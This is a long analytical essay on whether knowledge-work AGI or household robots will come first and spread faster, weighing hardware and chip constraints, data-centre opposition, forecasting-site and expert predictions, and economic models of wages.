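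Stairs are a serious obstacle for wheeled robots. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and a robot with a wheeled base could easily weigh more, so few owners would want to carry one upstairs every day. A family in a three-storey house could keep the robot on the floor with the kitchen and laundry, buy a second robot or do the other floors themselves. A humanoid can in principle climb stairs, but a fall could wreck the robot and hurt anyone below it. Clutter hinders both designs, so robots would have the most trouble moving around the homes with the most toys on the floor, where families have the most to gain from one.

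Repairing household robots would require a new local trade. If 13 million robots each needed two repairs a year, and a technician could do four a day for 230 days a year, the work would take about 28,000 technicians. Training that many is manageable over several years, but owners in the countryside might wait a long time for a visit. A manufacturer could keep its technicians busy by starting in a few cities, but that would slow its growth.

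Spare parts would compete with new robots for components. If each robot wore out one hand every 16 months, as in the earlier example of the Wuji Hand, 13 million robots would need about 9.5 million replacement hands a year. These hands would use the same small reducers as new robots, so if a maker ignored durability, repairs could use up much of its reducer supply.

Insurers do not have a long record of claims to help them price cover for household robots. They might exclude robots from ordinary home policies, charge a lot or forbid risky chores such as cooking. Landlords could also object to the robots. Renting robots instead of buying them makes insurance simpler, because the company that owns the robots can buy one policy for all of them.

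None of these obstacles is likely to keep a good robot out of homes altogether, but they make adoption uneven, with well-connected, single-storey homes in rich cities getting robots first.

### How many AI workers the chips could run

AGI also faces physical limits, but its starting capacity is much higher. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world's hardware could run. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip, so Li and Bye used forecasts of memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips companies could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once with the best current models, or billions with cheaper ones.

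Knowledge-work AGI might need more computing than current models. If it needed ten times as much, the low estimate would drop to 3.3 million agents. A tenth of the roughly eight million workplaces in the United States could still have four agents each. The chips for 10% adoption should therefore exist by the time AGI does, while the robots for 10% of homes would take years to build.

Doing half of all knowledge work is much harder. Running around the clock, 3.3 million agents would work as many hours as 14 million full-time employees. That is far too few hours to do half of the knowledge work in the United States unless each agent worked much faster than a person. A shortage of chips could therefore lengthen AGI's diffusion gap even if it didn't delay early adoption.

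Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Better software and chip designs also help. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so developers may have to ration their best models or charge more for them.

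### Electricity, local opposition and finance

AI chips need a building and a power supply, and large data centres take as long to build as Western robot factories. OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a campus in Ohio that may cost more than $500 billion, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. Construction was due to begin in 2026, with the first capacity ready in 2028. The campus would use about five times as much electricity as the 13 million household robots in the charging example.

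Many Americans don't want data centres nearby. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on them and favoured restrictions in 40. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

The measures are narrower than that result suggests. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that many apply only to large projects or for a short period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. But a common limit was 25 megawatts, and the Ohio campus would be 320 times that size, so the restrictions do affect the data centres AI developers most want.

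State politics could matter more than the local votes. Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing data-centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, and Texas has about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Analysts it cites expect tighter rules more than outright bans, and think companies may move projects to other states. That would delay some sites by months or years, but developers could still build elsewhere.

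Finance is the other risk. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. *Rampant AI demand for memory fuels deepening supply crunch for chips* (Wu, Mochizuki and Lee, 2026) reports that in February Amazon alone planned to invest up to $200 billion over the year. Ten million household robots at $20,000 each would also cost $200 billion. The world can afford a large robot industry, but investors will pay for it only once they believe that the robots work. Data centres attracted the money earlier because customers were already paying for AI.

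### Why shortages limit copies more than the first AGI

A developer needs only part of the world's computing capacity to create the first AGI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of that capacity at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving all its customers. In a shortage, a company that thought it was close to AGI could divert chips from its cheaper products or outbid other buyers. Once training was complete, a small part of one data centre could run the first copy.

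Shortages could still postpone the first AGI if it required many more experiments or a training run far larger than any so far. A collapse in investment would harm research more than a local moratorium, because it would affect every site at once. But a delay in opening new data centres mostly affects how many customers can use a model and how much they pay.

The same distinction applies to robots. A laboratory can build one capable robot with a few dozen reducers, regardless of global supply.

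### Competition for memory chips

Robots and data centres both need memory chips, which are scarce. Wu and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI data centres were taking so much of the supply that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large companies expected shortages to limit their production. SK Hynix, one of the largest memory makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030 (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*).

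The shortage has already changed the design of a humanoid. Musk announced in the autumn of 2026 that Tesla would halve the memory of its AI5 chip from 144 to 72 gigabytes. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Eyes Worst Week In 2 Months As Q3 Delivery Numbers Loom* quotes him calling this the "only way to get enough volume for Optimus production". He expected almost no loss of performance, since memory speed matters more than size. According to BuzzArena's *Tesla veut faire d’Optimus un robot produit en masse*, he later settled on 96 gigabytes because no other customer was buying the smallest version. Tesla also plans to use the chip in its cars and AI data centres, so its own projects compete for it.

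At 96 gigabytes each, 13 million robots would need about 1.25 billion gigabytes of memory. That is as much as 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300 racks contain, and Epoch AI counted only 21,000 sold by the time of its study. The comparison overstates the robots' demand on memory factories, because data centres use a different kind of memory that takes more factory capacity per gigabyte. Even so, memory could limit robot production, as reducers do.

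Data centres would probably outbid robot makers for chips, because a chip in a data centre can serve paying customers all day, while a household robot's chip sits idle whenever the robot is charging. If AGI came first, it could help engineers design better robots, but demand for more copies of it would also make the robots' memory more expensive. Robot makers could put less memory in each robot by running larger models remotely, but those models would take up capacity in the same crowded data centres.

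## What forecasters and surveyed experts expect

Most published forecasts predict when someone will first develop a technology rather than when a tenth of homes or offices will use it. On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, the median date was August 2032 for a reliable general household robot and April 2033 for AGI. The AGI question requires the AI to assemble a model car by controlling a robot, so its date covers both AGI and dexterous robots, and the eight-month gap may not mean that forecasters expect robots first.

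### Forecasts for household robots

The August 2032 median came from 53 forecasters in autumn 2025. They gave a one-in-four chance of such a robot before late April 2029, and the same chance that it would come after June 2038.

Other robot questions attracted even fewer people, and their answers are hard to reconcile. Sixteen forecasters on Metaculus expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general public* (2024) asks about a robot that can change a baby's nappy safely and without help, and the median of its 18 forecasters was July 2041, nine years later. Some gap makes sense, because parents have to be able to buy the nappy robot, while a single prototype could build the house. But the small number of forecasters probably explains much of the difference.

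On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030* stood at 49% in December 2025, down from 67% in January. About 640 people had traded on it by December. When one trader asked why the price hadn't risen, another answered that timelines in general had become longer.

Forecasters have become more confident that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. The forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks* rose from 45% in late 2025 to 74% in July 2026, with 112 people taking part. They cited falling Chinese prices and an April result from Physical Intelligence, among other reasons. This standard is much easier to meet than that of a general household robot, since a machine could learn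 new tasks from video and still do them badly.

Forecasts of household adoption are scarcer. In December 2026, 18 Metaculus forecasters estimated that robots would meet 3.77 of the listed criteria for "large diffusion" in American homes before 2033. That figure can't be converted into a share of homes. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) is easier to interpret. In October 2025, its 23 forecasters expected makers to sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031.

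That number is almost certainly too high. If growth is steady, Bank of America's projected shipments from 2026 to 2030 total about 2.4 million humanoids of every kind, and most of the early ones would go to industry. The "clearly achievable" production estimate in the previous section was only two to three million by the end of 2030, even with a sudden leap in demand at the end of 2027. The forecasters may have considered demand without checking whether factories could meet it.

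Bank of America expects household humanoids much later. Lichtenberg reports that the bank projects three billion humanoids by 2060, with 62% of them in homes. That would be about 1.9 billion, or four for every five of today's households. If each of the three billion lasted ten years, makers would have to build 300 million a year, 250 times the 1.2 million that the bank projects for 2030. Output would need to double eight times, or about once every three and a half years, which is slow compared with recent growth. Lichtenberg places household humanoids in the 2040s. An older forecast, Macquarie's *Are we turning a corner on the humanoid robot age*, has humanoids entering homes between the late 2030s and the 2050s. Neither investment bank expects mass household use soon, even though banks can earn money from enthusiasm about a new industry.

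Robot makers' targets are the earliest and least reliable predictions. The Robot Report (2026) wrote in January that 1X expected to ship its first robots to American homes that year, but deliveries had not begun by early November. Musk has warned that the rollout of Tesla's Optimus to the public, planned for late 2027, will be "agonizingly slow". In October 2025, the median forecast among 161 Metaculus forecasters was that sales to American consumers would start in May 2029. They gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027. Their scepticism seems justified, given Tesla's record of missed targets.

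Rodney Brooks is more sceptical. Since 2018 he has published dates before which he thinks particular developments will not happen, and he reviews them every year. He thinks a robot that can merely get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, will not be available before 2030 as an expensive product or before 2035 as an affordable one. He also expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes for them by 2040. In his mid-2026 review, Brooks wrote that both dates for the home robot might be too early, because nobody had shown the ability even in a laboratory. He thinks the "homes" in companies' demonstrations resemble film sets, with wide, clear walkways.

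Figure's trial in rented homes a few weeks later weakens Brooks's complaint about film sets, but the trial did not test stairs, so it doesn't meet his standard either. His dates are compatible with the Metaculus median of August 2032 only if robots learn to do housework within about two years of learning to get around the house.

### Forecasts for AGI

Forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to 2040, partly because they refer to different things. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced in November 2026 that he had changed his mind, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Ege Erdil, whose essay on Moravec's paradox was mentioned earlier, gave his estimates later that month in a debate that Patel published. The Metaculus forecast is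 taken from Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised, Tested, and Publicly Announced?*, and the market price is from Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*.

| Forecast | Made in | People | What counts | Physical tasks? | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 6 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% before 2028 |
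| Patel | November 2026 | 1 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | Not specified | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | 1 | Full automation | Not specified | Median 2040 |
| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | 1 | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 249 | AI that could do any intellectual task a person can | No | 29% before 2029 |
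| Longterm Wiki (Metaculus) | February 2026 | 1,800 | One system that passes four tests | Yes | Median April 2033 |

Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard than knowledge-work AGI. If they are right, knowledge-work AGI should arrive no later than that. They also think AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although the group is urging companies to slow down.

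Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and a guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI alone had sped progress up 1.7-fold. They then extended the trend in several ways. Assuming that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, they get an AI that can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027. Extending staff members' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027.

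The agreement among these methods offers little reassurance, because several depend on the same estimate from one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. AI's own contribution might be only 1.3-fold, the bottom of that range, which would support later dates.

The forecasters are also not independent of one another. In June, Alexander wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's then-current timelines, though he preferred Lifland's later dates to those of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. His median of 2034 might well be earlier now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes many people revising their timelines in response to the METR report. Forecasts that move after the same report provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in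 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that others are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

Erdil is the clearest dissenter. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date of 2040 is for full automation, which may include manual work, so his and Patel's dates could differ more than their views on AI do.

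Only Alexander forecasts AI's ability and its use separately. He gives a 25% chance that the diffusion gap for knowledge work will be less than three years, and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. Adding his medians for ability and for the gap gives a rough date of 2044, about when Bank of America expects humanoids to enter homes. On these forecasts, AGI's lead nearly disappears by the last stage of adoption. But his gap ends only when AI does half of all knowledge work, a far stricter standard than being in some homes. If adoption instead meant regular use in a tenth of workplaces, AGI would still be years ahead.

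### The model car in Metaculus's AGI question

The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass four tests. It must hold a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify it as a computer, average at least 90% on a broad test of knowledge, do well on a programming test, and, at least once, assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions.

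The forecast is therefore for the date when AI passes the last of the tests. Suppose AI had a 71% chance of passing all three computer-based tests by April 2033 and, independently, a 71% chance of passing the model car test by then. The chance of both would be 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so April 2033 would be the median for the whole question even though the median for each part would be earlier. AI could therefore pass the computer-based tests years before 2033, and the site's forecast could still be right. *Forecasting AGI* likewise treats the question as only a rough proxy for when AGI will arrive.

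This definition partly settles the order, because AGI in this sense can't come before a robot dexterous enough to build the model car. It can still come before a household robot, because assembling a kit on a workbench doesn't require working in an unfamiliar kitchen, succeeding 95% of the time or coping with a toddler. Forecasters may not consider assembly the hardest test. In autumn 2025, 219 of them gave a median date of March 2027 for a machine that could build with LEGO as well as a kindergarten child, although a 1:8 Ferrari is much harder to build.

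Manifold's AGI questions cover only intellectual tasks, which makes them a better comparison. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15% in May 2026, and the 2029 version had stood at 29% in April. If one more year added another 14 points, AGI before 2030 would have stood at about 43%, slightly below the 49% for a household robot by the same date. So traders seem to have expected the two at about the same time. Both sets of forecasts predate autumn 2026, when Figure published its home trials and the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward.

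### Why two medians don't give the odds of an order

Even two up-to-date medians with perfect definitions wouldn't be enough to work out which technology will probably come first. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2034 or 2039, and household robots in 2031, 2036 or 2041. The medians are 2034 for AGI and 2036 for robots. The chance that AGI comes first depends on which dates go together:

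| Relationship between the dates | Possible pairs (AGI, robots) | Chance that AGI is first |
|---|---|---:|
| They move together | 2029 and 2031; 2034 and 2036; 2039 and 2041 | 100% |
| They are unrelated | All nine combinations, equally likely | 67% |
| Early AGI delays robots | 2029 and 2041; 2034 and 2031; 2039 and 2036 | 33% |

Earlier AGI would mean earlier household robots if AGI did much of the remaining work on them, or if the same advances in machine learning helped both. But early AGI would delay the robots if it took the investment and memory chips they need, in which case slow progress on AGI would leave more for robot makers.

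If both dates follow a bell curve, there is a general formula:

**P(AGI first) = Φ(d ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Aσ_R))**

Here d is the number of years by which the robots' median is later than AGI's, σ_A and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two dates, and ρ is their correlation. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. With d = 2 and both standard deviations at five years, the probability that AGI comes first is 61% if the dates are uncorrelated, 74% at a correlation of 0.8, and 90% at 0.95.

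A high correlation also makes the result more sensitive to errors in the medians. If the robots' median were eight months earlier than AGI's, as on Metaculus, the same formula with a correlation of 0.95 would give AGI only a 34% chance of coming first. So a definition that moves one median by a couple of years can change which is more likely to come first.

The correlation is probably positive and fairly high, and a little evidence suggests that forecasters agree. In February 2025, Manifold's *Will 10K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* listed AGI before 2028 at 45% and a million humanoids by the same date at 27%. By June, Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* listed them at 27% and 20%. But both probabilities should have fallen anyway with the deadline four months closer, so these two pairs are only weak evidence that forecasters see a correlation.

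Forecasting sites could avoid the problem by asking directly whether household robots or AGI will arrive first, or when household robots will arrive if AGI arrives in 2030.

### Direct forecasts of the order

Very few people have forecast which would come first. Eric Jang, then head of AI at 1X, a company that sells household robots, argued in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024) that AGI without a body and AGI in robots should arrive at roughly the same time. His argument assumes that robotics and language models pose the same engineering problems and that the hardware is ready. Figure's results with Index partly support the first assumption, since more video improved its robots much as more text improves language models. The second looks wrong, or at least premature, given Tesla's trouble with hands and durability.

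Manifold has a market on whether AGI will arrive before makers have built a million humanoids. That comes closer to the question, but a humanoid need not do housework. In Manifold's *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, a robot counts if it walks on two legs, has hands that can grip, runs for an hour without external power and can carry a 5-kilogram box for ten metres. Robots that greet visitors in car showrooms could qualify, while a wheeled robot that did all of a family's laundry would not. The 2033 market stood at 76%, with only 19 traders.

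Forecasts of the lag between a working robot and mass use are more informative about adoption. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or more robots. His example is Starship's pavement delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. When he saw them at a university, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, and Lee couldn't identify a missing technical breakthrough that explained the delay. On this view, households would adopt robots long after AGI unless a working prototype came a decade before AGI or AGI shortened the lag.

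### Surveys of experts

Older surveys got the order backwards. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, later published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median AI researcher expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee in under six years. The median forecast for proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was more than 40 years. Ten years after the survey, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Robots could fold single garments with 99% success, but most were still slower than a person.

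In their defence, the researchers were forecasting only one chore, laundry, which robots can practise at a table. Their laundry forecast was off by perhaps five to ten years, and their mathematics forecast by more than thirty.

Surveys are also very sensitive to wording. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median date was 2047. For every *occupation*, the median was 2116. Both questions include manual work, and an occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date. The survey is therefore too imprecise for choosing between AGI in 2032 and AGI in 2036.

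Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2023), in *The Future(s) of Unpaid Work*, asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 domestic tasks could be automated. The experts' average estimate was 39% within ten years, ranging from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping. British experts were slightly more optimistic than Japanese ones. Ordering groceries online saves time without a robot, so part of the 39% may come from software. By late 2026 the robots in ordinary homes were still mostly vacuums and lawnmowers, but it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

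The most careful recent survey of AI experts was out of date within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly. Its *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance were the same every year. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

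This early success suggests that the panel's other AI forecasts may be cautious, though one success doesn't refute a 60% forecast. Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging the forecasts removes much of the disagreement but doesn't reduce the experts' own uncertainty.

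In a different LEAP result, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario of AI progress as the best match for what had happened. This has often been misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records a correction. The figure is a forecast of other people's opinions and can't easily be converted into a probability. In LEAP's eighth wave, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presented in June, the panel answered questions about AGI timelines, but did so before that autumn's results in mathematics and the METR report.

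### How forecasters have been wrong

Forecasts of household robots have mostly been too early. Juniper Research forecast consumer robots in 2015, but the ones that arrived were at best vacuums. AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, part of a 2016 report by a Stanford-led panel, described signs that the slow growth of home robots would change within fifteen years. It cited, among other reasons, phone chips that outperformed the supercomputers of a decade earlier. The chips did arrive, but computing power turned out not to be the main obstacle to robots doing chores such as washing up.

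Brooks has done better, and by his own account he has mostly erred by being too optimistic. In 2018 he expected funders to respond to ageing populations by paying for research on robots that help people wash and get out of bed. They didn't, and he now thinks such robots are much further away than his original date of 2028. His record deserves some weight, but he scores his own predictions, and a "no earlier than" date can only be wrong if the event happens before it, so a forecaster can avoid errors by choosing very late dates.

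Sceptics have sometimes underestimated robots too. One commenter on Manifold's question about a million humanoids thought production would stay under 2,500 a year until the end of the decade, but makers built about 16,000 in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* admits to having predicted that investment would trail off. Investment roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025 because investors were willing to pay for the possibility that AI would make the robots useful. These mistakes were about manufacturing and investment, so they aren't evidence that robots have become good at housework sooner than expected.

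AI forecasts have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction that AI would write 90% of code. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and a forecast graded as a miss may have been nearly right. For example, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's Claude Code saying in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis, by contrast, was still far from being met six years after its deadline.

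The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress within a year. In February 2026 it judged that AI was progressing at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*, and Observer reports that the group moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Then the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three months before the November update, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's figures implied below 4%. Forecasts that shift this much within months can't reliably measure a gap of a year or two between AGI and household robots.

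Thin participation adds to the problem. In February 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of 10,000 humanoids before 2028 at 87% and the chance of 10,000 before 2029 at 84%. The second figure must be at least as high as the first, since any robots built before 2028 also count for 2029. Traders in a busy market would have corrected the error quickly. Prices from a few dozen people betting play money could easily be wrong by ten points, which is more than the difference between Manifold's prices for AGI and household robots.

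Robot forecasts have usually been too optimistic and the latest AI forecasts too cautious, which is a reason to move the robot dates later and the AGI dates earlier. The correction for robots should be smaller than their history alone suggests, because robots increasingly depend on the same AI whose progress has surprised people. But on Metaculus, moving the robot median just nine months later, or the AGI median nine months earlier, would put AGI first, even under a definition that requires AGI to build a model Ferrari.

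## Economic models of AGI first and robots first

Most goods and services take both mental and physical work. A hospital, for example, needs people to diagnose patients and people to change the sheets. Economists call such inputs complements, because having more of one makes the other more valuable. If AGI came well before robots, mental work would become plentiful while physical work stayed scarce, and the reverse would happen if robots came first.

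Nobody has observed an economy with AGI or general robots, so the growth and wage figures below come from models, except where they describe the past.

### A model with two kinds of work

Let C be the amount of mental work in an economy and P the amount of physical work. A simple model of output, Y, is:

**Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P)**

If C and P are both 1, output is 1. If AGI then makes mental work unlimited, the term 0.5/C falls to zero and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. Output does no more than double because the economy still has the same amount of physical work.

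The marginal product of an input is the extra output per unit from adding a little more of it, and it determines pay in a competitive market. In this model, the marginal product of physical work is 0.5 × (Y/P)². It rises from 0.5 to 2 when mental work becomes unlimited, so physical work becomes four times as valuable while output only doubles.

Adding robots then raises output further. Real computing capacity is finite, so suppose AI raises C to 10 instead of infinity. Output is 1.82 and the marginal product of physical work is 1.65. If robots raise P to 10 as well, output rises to 10 and the marginal product of physical work falls back to 0.5. (If C really were infinite, output would be 2P, and the marginal product would stay at 2 however many robots there were.)

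The table shows who receives the income if people supply one unit of each kind of work, machines supply the rest, and nobody changes jobs.

| Order | C | P | Output | Mental workers | Physical workers | Machine owners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither technology | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| AGI first | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| Robots first | 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
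| Both | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.00 |

If AGI comes first, its owners receive only about 8% of output, because competition makes mental work very cheap. They could keep much more if a few companies controlled AGI and kept prices high. With both AGI and robots, machine owners receive 90% of output.

In practice, people would change jobs. If all the mental workers in the AGI-first case moved to physical work, P would be 2 and each worker would earn 1.34. That is less than the 1.65 that physical workers earned before the move, but still 2.7 times the original pay. This estimate is too optimistic because the model leaves out tools and buildings. For example, twice as many cleaners in the same number of hotels wouldn't do twice as much cleaning.

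### How easily mental work can replace physical work

The doubling limit depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The general formula is:

**Y = (0.5C^ρ + 0.5P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

The example above has an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(C × P). The next table keeps P at 1 and increases only mental work.

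| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the mental work | Output with a million times | Limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.33 | 18.8 | 71,000 | None |

The limit disappears once the elasticity reaches 1. At 0.9, the limit is 512 times the economy's present size, which is hardly a constraint. Showing that AGI alone would have modest effects therefore requires evidence that the elasticity is well below 1, not just that mental and physical work are complements.

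The elasticity can change as well. A video consultation replaces a trip to a clinic, and more services might move online if AI made them very cheap, but nobody can wash a patient by video call.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains when physical resources stay fixed. Kording illustrated this in Penn Today with the example of restacking books on a table. A cleverer person might do it faster, but moving the books by hand still takes a minimum amount of time.

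Kording and Marinescu model the economy as an intelligence sector and a physical sector. The physical sector includes surgery and classroom teaching, which take a lot of thought but have to happen in person. Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, so the model uses 0.6, an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can substitute machines for workers.

They first hold the amounts of AI and physical equipment constant while AI takes over more intelligence tasks. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs and share the same equipment. Doubling the equipment raises peak wages.

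The results change if the amount of AI also grows. If the amount of AI doubles every six months and full automation of intelligence tasks takes five years, wages rise throughout and then level off. With slower AI growth and an elasticity of substitution of 1.33, wages fall before full automation but can later grow without limit. Easier substitution is therefore worse for workers during the transition but better for them in the long run.

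The rise and fall in wages is a possibility, not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu set the physical sector's weight in the economy at 0.20 partly to illustrate that pattern, and wages never fall when the weight is 0.35.

Observations so far don't settle the matter. Kording and Marinescu cite a Danish study in which workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and a 2024 American survey that implied a 1.4% saving across all workers. These small effects are consistent with saturation, but also with weak early models that people were still learning to use. Employment data they cite imply that the share of workers in less exposed jobs, such as food preparation, had been falling, when it should have been rising if AI were already pushing office workers into physical jobs.

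### The race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Automation displaces workers, but investment gives them more equipment for the remaining tasks. The model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

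| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise, with output growing about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in five years | All tasks | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

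Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can do every human task, so AGI and robots arrive together in their two AGI scenarios. In the 20-year version, output eventually grows by 18% a year. Their "bout of automation" scenario is the closest to AGI first, and they suggest that rapid automation of cognitive jobs could cause it. Wages recover in that scenario because many tasks still need people and investment eventually catches up, but the nine years this takes would be a large part of a displaced worker's career.

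A scarce natural resource makes the outlook for wages worse. When minerals or land account for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI also automates research, technological progress raises wages again. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds on a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo and explicitly separates mental from physical tasks. In Restrepo's model, AGI eventually does all the essential work and workers' share of income approaches zero. Bara assumes that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as mental ones. In a numerical example, machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years but all the physical work only after 92. In between, workers receive half of all income.

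Neither result is strong evidence. The figure of one half comes directly from the weight Bara gives to physical work. The 80-year gap comes from assuming that computing capacity grows 22% a year. At the actual recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the same calculation gives a gap of 13.5 years. The calculation also treats robots as a computing problem, so it leaves out hands, factories and safety tests.

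Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is more detailed about AI but less useful for comparing what happens if AGI or robots come first. Investment in chips and research lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more AI. Users can test how growth changes if chip production is slow to expand or some tasks are hard to automate. But tasks in the model differ only in complexity, not in whether they are manual or cognitive, and the model can't calculate wages. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction between manual and cognitive work is probably important because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world.

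### Newer models from 2026

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled the automation of cognitive work up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI developer. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows 15% a year. At that rate output doubles in five years, and a doubling is the entire gain available from mental work in the example at the start. Growth that fast could last much longer only if physical production also expanded or the elasticity were higher.

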